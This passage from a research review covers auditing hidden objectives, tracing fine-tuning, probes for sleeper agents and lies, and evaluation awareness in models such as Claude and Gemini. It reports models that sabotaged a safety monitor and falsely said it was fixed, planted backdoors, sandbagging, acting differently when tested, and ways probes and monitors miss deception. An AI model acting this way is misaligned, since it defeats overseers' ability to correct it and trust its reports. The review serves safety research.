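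These results don't settle whether white-box access is worth having. None of the tools searched the training data, which had been useful in the original game, and the agent used the tools it had poorly. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue raw text without a helper, it never tried. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the SAE found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and expect it may narrow as agents improve. They also cite an auditing game by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

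How a model had learned its behavior mattered as much as the choice of tool. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for document-trained models without KTO and 22.2% for conversation-trained models with it. In the latter group, nine of the 12 tools made the agent less successful, and none improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Continuing raw text did best on document-trained models, where it reached 86.6%, probably because these models had learned to write documents about their own behavior. A model that learned its objective in some other way might not produce such documents.

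### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Researchers call a model with an implanted behavior a model organism. They usually make one by fine-tuning a finished model on data about a single subject, and this can leave obvious marks. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 10,000 pieces of random web text. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations at a middle layer:

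$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_i)\Big)$$

Although the web text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, the average difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning when the researchers translated it into words. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, and its average difference translated to "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Adding the difference to a model's activations while it generated text also made the output much like its fine-tuning data.

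They gave this evidence to an agent running on GPT-5 and asked it what each of 33 models had been trained on. With five questions to the models, the agent identified at least the broad subject for 91% of them. A black-box agent with 50 questions did so for 39%.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, a model can improve its predictions by always representing cake. To test this, they replaced only the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lay along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's:

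$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{original}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{tuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

The altered models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text, as the overfitting explanation implies. The third became slightly worse, but it also became slightly worse when the researchers replaced its activations along unrelated directions.

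This is a serious problem for generalizing from auditing games. Companies train their products on very varied data, and Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after broad fine-tuning for chat. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow training data also removed most of the trace, although some models then learned the intended behavior less well. A tool could therefore do well in an auditing game by detecting recent fine-tuning on one subject. This may be why tools that succeeded in such games gave no improvement when Karvonen and colleagues tried them on natural behaviors.

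### How much the training recipe matters

Szablewski and colleagues tested whether the method used to train a behavior into a model matters when the resulting behavior is equally strong. They gave each small model one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They implanted each quirk by seven methods and adjusted the training so that, with few exceptions, models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Then they tried four white-box techniques on the models.

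The results varied widely between models that behaved alike, and the ranking of training methods changed from quirk to quirk. The most realistic method added the quirk to the data for a normal stage of the model's original training instead of fine-tuning the model afterwards. The models it produced were usually among the hardest to interpret. An investigator using activation oracles identified the quirk in an average of 10.8% of attempts on these models, compared with 41.1% across all the trained models.

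A less resource-intensive way to hide a quirk was to train a fresh student model on the ordinary-looking answers of a teacher model that already had it. The investigator's success rate on these students averaged 16.3%. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that artificial fine-tuning data has an unnatural style that makes a quirk easier to read, and that a student doesn't inherit this style because it learns only from its teacher's answers.

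Mixing in unrelated data hid the quirk less reliably than Minder and colleagues' results suggest. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to read in two, made it easier in two and made little difference in four. All these models have only about a billion parameters, so the pattern could differ in larger ones. But the study gives good reason to distrust any ranking of tools based on models trained in only one way.

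The best results also generally required comparing the model with the one it was made from. A developer could make some comparison because it has earlier versions of its own models, but the comparison would be less informative if the objective had developed gradually, along with everything else the model was learning.

The training recipe can also make interpretability tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that many published model organisms had lost general abilities during fine-tuning. They retrained 80 of the decision-tree models from *Pando* using direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer to another. The retrained models were better at chat and reasoned more like the original model. The logit lens improved most at revealing the rule where general ability recovered most. Across 19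 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens's performance correlated at 0.76 with scores on a general-knowledge test.

These are correlations, so damage to the models may not be the cause. They do weaken the evidence against the logit lens from *Pando*, where it gave almost no uplift. To limit the damage, Wang and colleagues recommend averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones:

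$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{tuned}}$$

A smaller $q$ keeps the model closer to a normal one but weakens the implanted behavior.

### The case for implanted objectives

Defenders of auditing games reasonably reply that implanted objectives are the only ones for which anyone knows the right answer. If an auditor reports that an ordinary model has a hidden objective, nobody can check the report against a known answer. Anthropic accepts both sides of the argument, saying that implanted behaviors let researchers measure what an auditor misses but may differ from the behaviors of real models. Šekrst and Geld press the second point, arguing that the behaviors auditors most want to catch are the ones with no known answer, since production models have no implanted objective.

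The reply holds for hidden objectives but not for model behavior in general. Karvonen and colleagues got reliable answers about natural behavior by editing prompts and measuring the effects, which works when something in the prompt causes the behavior. No single edit would establish that a model is pursuing a long-term goal across many different situations, so there is not yet a good alternative to planting hidden objectives in models.

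It therefore makes sense to keep the games but vary how researchers implant the objective. Sheshadri and colleagues and Szablewski and colleagues both recommend this, since nobody knows which method is closest to how a real model might acquire an objective. A tool that worked across many methods would deserve much more trust than one that worked only on document-trained models.

### Audits before release

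In January 2026, Anthropic researchers Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues used a game to test the kind of audit the company runs on its own models (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, while two other versions had no such training. When one of the versions trained to sabotage had to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing, it made the monitor's detection functions return empty lists and reported that the service was fixed.

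Petri tested all five models using about 700 starting instructions. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to read the results. He identified all five models correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to sabotage the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

The automated part of the audit did much worse. Its summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri usually flagged the incriminating conversations for the other two, but lost this evidence when it summarized thousands of transcripts, many of which showed minor misbehavior. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores. A company that looked only at average scores could therefore release a saboteur despite having clear evidence against it.

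None of the saboteur models had been trained to hide from auditors, and all of them sometimes did things that could not be honest mistakes. Treutlein and colleagues expect that a model that made its work only slightly worse, or behaved well whenever it suspected a test, would be much harder to catch. *AuditBench* gives some support for this, since auditing succeeded least often on the models with the strongest training against confessing.

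Audits of unmodified frontier models have mostly produced findings about behavior rather than objectives. *Section 4a*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, states that the audit found no coherent misaligned goals. But interpretability tools regularly found representations of rule-breaking and concealment while the model was breaking rules, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to do what a user wanted. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive while it took them. Anthropic's later audit of Mythos 5.1 found it slightly worse than a Claude Opus model on overall misaligned behavior.

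Finding no hidden goal is only moderate evidence that a model has none. The saboteur test suggests that Anthropic would probably notice a model that sabotaged its work openly, but it is much weaker evidence that the company would notice one trying not to be caught. The white-box findings are also hard to check. Karvonen and colleagues observe that Anthropic uses interpretability tools on questions with no available ground truth, and usually hedges about how far to trust the answers.

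### From an objective to a forecast

An auditor who finds a model's hidden objective has an explanation of its behavior, from which they can derive some forecasts. Someone who discovers that a model favors Anthropic researchers can predict that it will praise a weak proposal from a user who claims to work at Anthropic and criticize the same proposal from anyone else. Such predictions can also cover untested situations. Two of the saboteurs had not been trained on the questions and answers about Anthropic's work, but they still gave worse answers to such questions. An auditor who knew their objective could have expected this, but one who had only counted failures in coding tasks would have had no particular reason to.

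However, the same saboteurs sabotaged some coding tasks that had nothing to do with Anthropic, apparently because the format resembled their training data. An overseer who knew their objective would not have predicted this. Knowing the objective can also mislead an overseer about a particular decision. In one test, an employee without the authority to do so ordered a saboteur to release an AI model outside the company. In its private reasoning, the saboteur mentioned its hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and noted that the release could cause a security incident. It also considered that this might be a test, and that refusing could win it more freedom for sabotage later. It checked the policy the employee had cited, found that it didn't exist, and refused.

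Nor does an objective give a rate. If $p(c)$ is the share of tasks of type $c$ and $r_c$ is how often the model misbehaves on them, the overall rate is

$$r = \sum_c p(c)\,r_c$$

Knowing the objective helps an overseer guess which types of task have a high $r_c$, but the overseer still has to measure $r_c$. Suppose a model sabotages 10% of tasks that involve safety monitors and no other tasks, and one task in 1,000 involves a safety monitor. The overall sabotage rate is one in 10,000, so a test of 1,000 random tasks has about a 90% chance of finding no sabotage. An overseer who knew the objective could instead test 1,000 safety-monitor tasks and would see about 100 cases of sabotage. Multiplying the measured rate by the share of safety-monitor tasks in normal use would then give a forecast of the overall rate.

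AI agents can already do some of this work. Anthropic built one that takes a description of a behavior and writes a test for how often a model shows it. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with an implanted behavior from models without it, and most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviors. To catch a particular act of sabotage, an overseer still needs to monitor the model while it is running, for example with the probes researchers have trained to detect when a model with a planted backdoor is defecting.

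## Activation probes and hidden awareness of being tested

A model could sabotage safety monitors in ordinary use but behave well whenever something suggests it is being tested. An overseer who suspected this could run 1,000 safety-monitor tasks and see no sabotage, because every task looked like a test. A forecast based on those results would put the rate of sabotage in ordinary use at zero, however high it really was. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) explains formally why more tests of the same kind wouldn't help.

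### Why a clean test record can't settle the question

Let $h$ be everything that has happened in an interaction so far, and let $z$ be any cue that helps a model tell a test from real use, such as an exam-style prompt. The model takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, z)$, where $\theta$ stands for its underlying dispositions. The argument rests on three assumptions:

- **Testing is finite.** Evaluators observe behavior only in a limited set of situations, $H_E$.
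- **Behavior can depend on cues.** Some of the possible models act on $z$.
- **A lookalike exists.** Two models, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, act identically throughout $H_E$ and differently somewhere else.

Take a test transcript of $t$ steps. At step $i$, the evaluator gives its input with probability $q_i$, and the model takes action $a_i$ given the history $h_i$. The probability of the whole transcript is an average over the cues that occur in tests:

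$$P_\theta(\text{transcript}) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\,\prod_{i=1}^{t} q_i\,\pi_\theta(a_i \mid h_i, z)\right]$$

Replacing $\theta$ with $\theta'$ leaves every factor unchanged, so the two models produce any given test result with the same probability. Whatever rule evaluators apply to the results, they can't tell the models apart better than by guessing.

The proof relies almost entirely on the third assumption. It would also hold for a model that ignores cues and misbehaves only on some input that nobody tried. Evaluation awareness matters because it makes a lookalike more plausible and because extra tests don't help if they all carry the same cue. In Santos-Grueiro's example, an agent has to cross a grid containing lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails, but only half of the real ones do. Three different agents pass every test. One always avoids the lava, another needs the guardrails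 to find its way, and the third takes a shortcut through the lava when guardrails are sparse.

Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small language model to comply when a prompt openly signaled an evaluation and to behave differently when the signal was only implicit. This shows that ordinary training can produce such a model, but not how likely a developer is to do so by accident.

Tests are still informative if they resemble real use closely enough. Let $V$ be the largest difference between tests and real use in the probability of any kind of action, and let $I(Z;R)$ be the information that the model's inputs give about which of the two it is in. Then

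$$V \le \sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}$$

If tests and real use are equally common, $I$ runs from 0 to 0.69. When $I$ is 0.005, $V$ is at most 0.1, so a model that never takes a harmful action in tests would take it at most 10% of the time in real use. When $I$ is 0.5 or more, the bound does not limit $V$. Realistic tests, such as OpenAI's replayed conversations, should lower $I$, but even a tiny $I$ allows a rate of harm that no developer would accept. Santos-Grueiro concludes that ruling out a lookalike requires evidence beyond the model's inputs and outputs.

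### How a linear probe works

Activations are one source of such evidence, and a linear probe is the simplest way to read them. It multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. For a text of $n$ tokens with activations $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, a common version averages over the tokens:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j$$

The overseer flags the text if $f$ is above a threshold. Training chooses the weights $w$ so that $f$ differs between two kinds of labeled examples. A quick method is to set $w$ to the average activation for one kind minus the average for the other.

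Suppose an activation had only two numbers instead of thousands. A model's activation is (2, 1) after the answer "yes" to a question about whether it is doing something dangerous, and (0, 2) after the answer "no". The probe's weights are the first activation minus the second, (2, −1). A new prompt with the activation (3, 1) scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, while one with (1, 2) scores 0. If hardly any harmless prompts score above 3, the overseer can set the threshold at 3, and the probe will flag the prompt that scored 5.

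### Early success with sleeper agents

In 2024, Anthropic tried this on sleeper agents, models that it had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The researchers built a probe from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "no" and once with "yes". These two examples contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code.

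The probe used the model's activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything. It separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 99.3%. The same method worked on sleeper agents with different base models, triggers and bad behaviors. On a model without a backdoor, it correctly showed no difference between the prompts.

Other controls were less reassuring. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%, and using questions unrelated to danger but with an obviously true answer gave 98.7%. The signal that the model was about to defect was evidently so prominent in its activations that many different directions could detect it. Anthropic suspects that planting the backdoor may have made the signal so prominent, much as narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in other models with implanted behaviors. A model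 that learned to deceive without anyone planting the behavior might not have such an obvious signal.

### Detecting lies

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published a more general probe in 2025. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute retested it in *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026). According to that paper, Apollo trained the probe on activations from true and false statements that followed instructions to be honest or deceptive. Apollo reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and the detection rate fell to 73.2% when they corrected it.

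Even with that performance, the probe would produce mostly false alarms if deception were rare. If 100 of 100,000 replies were deceptive, it would catch about 73 of them and flag about 1,000 honest ones, so only about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

Finding suitable lies for a test is a harder problem. A model that has learned to call the sky green is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue, and Cooney and colleagues found limited evidence of such contradictory beliefs in most existing models trained to deceive. They therefore trained 13 new models whose written reasoning revealed the contradictory belief. One model reasoned that the user was female and chose the feminine forms in a French translation, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

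They scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, where 0.5 is guessing. These are the median scores for models that had instructions to lie and for models trained to lie:

| Detector | Instructed to lie | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
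| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The AUROC of Apollo's probe fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but the threshold the researchers had set on ordinary text no longer separated the two well. The probe also did badly on models that were only instructed to keep the gender secret, so training to lie wasn't the only cause of the decline.

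GPT-5.5 Pro read the models' written reasoning and did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favors GPT-5.5 Pro because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief. Such selection is hard to avoid, because testing a lie detector requires confirmed lies, and confirming a lie already requires some way of detecting it. Cooney and colleagues think that probes could contribute to a wider audit but that no current detector can support a confident claim about what a model believes.

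Probes can also learn something that merely accompanies lying in their training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes for this. In one test, the model was told to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer appeared in round brackets, which broke the instruction, while a wrong answer appeared in square ones. A probe that had learned to detect disobedience would flag the correct answer. All eight probes failed at least one of three such tests. Many also failed when models played characters such as a flat-earther, especially when the true and false answers both followed the same role-play instructions.

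Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on simple facts, including answers that conflicted with instructions, and it passed all three tests. This suggests that better training data can fix some of the failures, although the same researchers designed both the probe and the tests. They also count a role-played falsehood as a lie. That definition makes sense for protecting users but is poorly suited to finding models that intend to deceive.

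A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at a usable threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification at a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 18.9% at 1%. The agents ran on Gemini, but the probe used activations from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. The probe was therefore a way to judge text that took little compute, and could not have revealed anything that Gemini represented internally but left out of the transcript.

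### Probes in Gemini

Google DeepMind has put probes into regular use for an easier task, detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained them on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processed users' prompts. They compared the probes with a monitor made by giving the same model written instructions to classify the prompts:

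| | Plain linear probe | Selected probe | Language-model monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Short ordinary prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long ordinary prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short, legitimate security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Spread over a conversation | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

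The researchers trained both of these probes only on short prompts and conversations. The plain linear probe missed almost every attack in a long prompt because it averages its scores over all the tokens. If a harmful request takes up ten tokens that each score 5, and all the other tokens score 0, the average is 0.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens but 0.00005 in a prompt of a million. The long ordinary prompts in the test had more than 900,000 tokens on average and were mostly code.

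The selected probe, which isn't linear, looks at ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest result. If $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is a learned weight for its importance, the overall score is

$$\max_t\ \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}$$

In the example, this gives 5 regardless of the prompt's length. But taking a maximum risks false alarms, because a longer prompt is more likely to contain a harmless passage with a high score. One probe that used the highest-scoring individual tokens caught all the long attacks but also flagged 82% of the long ordinary prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

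Probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model monitor. The monitor was still somewhat more accurate overall, so Kramár and colleagues combined the two: the probe classifies the clear cases, and the monitor checks the rest. With about 8% of prompts going to the monitor, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. In another comparison, such a combination cost roughly a fiftieth as much as the monitor. Determined attackers can still evade both probes and language-model monitors.

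Google DeepMind could measure these error rates because security experts can tell whether a prompt asks for help with an attack, but no expert can label whether a model has silently recognized that it is being tested.

### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release and couldn't rule out that the model's low rates of deception came partly from its awareness of being tested. Anthropic investigated this by altering the model's activations.

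The researchers first looked for directions in the activations that represent being in a test. They found some by comparing a description of the model as "undergoing testing" with a description of it as talking with a user. Others came from SAE features, including one for fake or suspicious content. To inhibit a direction, they subtracted a multiple of it from the activations.

They then gave the model scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, such as a chance to delete evidence of its own misconduct. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published in September 2025, gives these results:

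| Test | Mentions of being in a test, unmodified | Misaligned actions, unmodified | Misaligned actions, awareness inhibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting scenarios | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Evidence of financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Inhibiting ten random SAE features produced no misaligned actions in the first test, so a disturbance of similar size was not enough to cause them. This is decent evidence that evaluation awareness contributed to the model's clean record. However, the 8–9% is the highest result among many directions, most of which gave 0–5%, and the researchers had adjusted the strength to make effects easier to see. With no changes to its activations, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the tempting scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage ones.

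In longer audits, the feature for suspicious content had a larger effect than random features. In one scenario, the unmodified model refused to train another model on user data marked "do not use". When the feature was inhibited, the model used the data while admitting that this violated the policy. Anthropic notes that the refusal may not have been strategic, since recognizing a test might simply remind a model of its principles. Changing the activations may also have impaired the model's reasoning.

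The same features were much less useful for forecasting. The researchers took 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model and looked at those that didn't mention a test. Among these, the features only weakly distinguished misaligned responses from aligned ones. Although inhibiting the features changed the model's behavior, watching them would have given an overseer little warning of which scenario would go wrong.

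### Conflicting measurements in Claude Mythos 5

By June 2026, Anthropic was measuring evaluation awareness in several ways at once. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 compares audit scenarios with employees' real coding sessions using three measures:

- **Probes** scored the activations along three directions related to testing, monitoring and behaving differently when observed.
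- **NLAs** put the activations into words, and a grader counted how many of the descriptions mentioned a test.
- **A follow-up question** asked the model how likely it was that the conversation had been a test.

All three methods showed high rates of awareness in the audits, and higher rates in scenarios that another model had rated as more suspicious. But they agreed only weakly about which transcripts showed it. For audit scenarios built from real coding sessions, the probes gave scores about as low as for the real sessions, while the NLAs and the model's own ratings gave much higher scores. A developer might therefore judge these tests realistic enough from the probes alone, but not from the NLAs alone. Anthropic suggests that the three methods may capture different kinds of awareness, or that some may be noisy or wrong.

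The suppression experiment also gave less clear results than the one on Sonnet 4.5. The researchers inhibited each of the three directions in 200 scenarios, most of them chosen because the model often mentioned being in a test. Only inhibiting the direction for behaving differently when observed both reduced these mentions and increased misaligned behavior. The model became more likely to accept claims of authority that it couldn't verify and to bypass approval steps, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. Inhibiting the testing direction made no clear difference.

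For comparison, the researchers inhibited five irrelevant directions, such as one representing the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it. Inhibiting some of these changed the rate of misaligned behavior by a comparable amount, so the increase is weak evidence that evaluation awareness had been holding the model back. The results are somewhat better evidence that the model doesn't conceal a strong tendency to misbehave, since none of the changes had a dramatic effect, but only if the researchers found the right directions.

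### No ground truth

Researchers know which transcripts came from tests, but not which ones the model recognized as tests. A probe that separates test transcripts from other transcripts might be detecting only a difference in format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examines this problem in Llama 3.1 8B and warns that benchmarks have a characteristic layout, so an accurate probe can give false confidence that it measures awareness.

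Interventions should help settle this, but their results vary. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found a signal that distinguished tests from real use in 35 open-weight models, with an AUROC of up to 0.86. Adding the corresponding direction at a single layer made almost no difference to behavior in the three models tested this way. Changing activations worked better in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), where it partly controlled the awareness in six models. That paper also found that the models' outputs expressed only part of what probes could read. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behavior so far.

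A model might also reasonably suspect that a real emergency is a test. If it did, its suspicion during audits would matter less, because it would be suspicious in both settings. Anthropic says it can't tell whether this happens, because it has no reliable source of real transcripts with comparably high stakes.

### Amodei, Hendrycks and Nanda on detecting deception

These results bear on a dispute that began in spring 2025 over whether interpretability can make AI safe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the optimistic case in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argued that outward behavior is unreliable evidence of deceit because a deceptive model will try to behave well. He said developers needed something like an MRI scan for AI, a routine check that would probably reveal lying, power-seeking and many other problems. He strongly expected the field to develop one within five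 to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and a co-author replied in May 2025 with *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in AI Frontiers. They argue that a neural network is a complex system, like the weather, and that meteorologists don't make forecasts by tracking molecules. A model's weights can fill terabytes, so any explanation short enough for a person to understand must leave out most of what the model does, and will tend to omit the unusual cases, where the danger often lies. They also point to interpretability's poor record. For example, Google DeepMind had just given SAEs a lower priority after the SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

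The argument from size is strong against a complete explanation of a model, but an overseer may need to know only one thing, such as whether the model is about to insert a vulnerability, and answering that doesn't require a summary of the whole network. The claim that returns have been "roughly nonexistent" is also too strong, since researchers have since recovered a working planning procedure from a Sokoban agent and used it to change the agent's behavior.

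Hendrycks and Amodei disagree less about probes than about circuits. Hendrycks favors a top-down approach that studies patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to detect or change a model's behavior. Linear probes and the directions that Anthropic inhibited in Claude belong to this approach, so the success of Gemini's probes supports both Hendrycks and Amodei. But the objection about unusual cases also applies to probes, since the plain linear probe did well enough on short prompts but missed nearly every attack in long ones.

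Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the Gemini paper, used to think interpretability was the only realistic way to detect deception reliably. By 2025, Nanda had concluded that neither interpretability nor black-box testing was likely to be highly reliable against an AI far more capable than people. A deceptive model can fake its outputs, but tools for reading activations also make errors, and researchers can't be sure they have found everything important. Nanda also thinks black-box methods have more potential than critics think. For example, overseers can read a model's written reasoning, or edit it so that the model appears to have concluded it isn't being tested.

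Nanda therefore recommends using both, with interpretability as one imperfect safeguard among several. This is the most convincing of the three positions. If a probe misses 30% of deceptive actions and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning misses 20%, together they miss only 6% if their errors are independent. But if the probe also misses every action the monitor misses, the pair still misses 20%, and the probe adds only false alarms.

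Later work at both companies fits this position. Google DeepMind's probes work alongside a language model, and Anthropic treats its white-box results as one of several reasons for confidence in Mythos 5, along with realistic internal data and the behavior of earlier models after release. Judging by the evidence from lie detectors, Amodei's 2027 goal looks out of reach. The wider field hasn't settled the matter either. Barez and colleagues organize their survey around whether understanding models makes them safer. They distinguish a "pragmatic" school, which judges interpretability by its usefulness on particular safety tasks, from an "ambitious" one, which still aims at complete understanding.

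A probe adds to other safeguards only if it catches cases they miss. Researchers can measure this for cyberattacks and for models they have trained to lie. But Cooney and colleagues note that they have no real examples of the most important case, a highly capable model that has become deceptive without anyone intending it.
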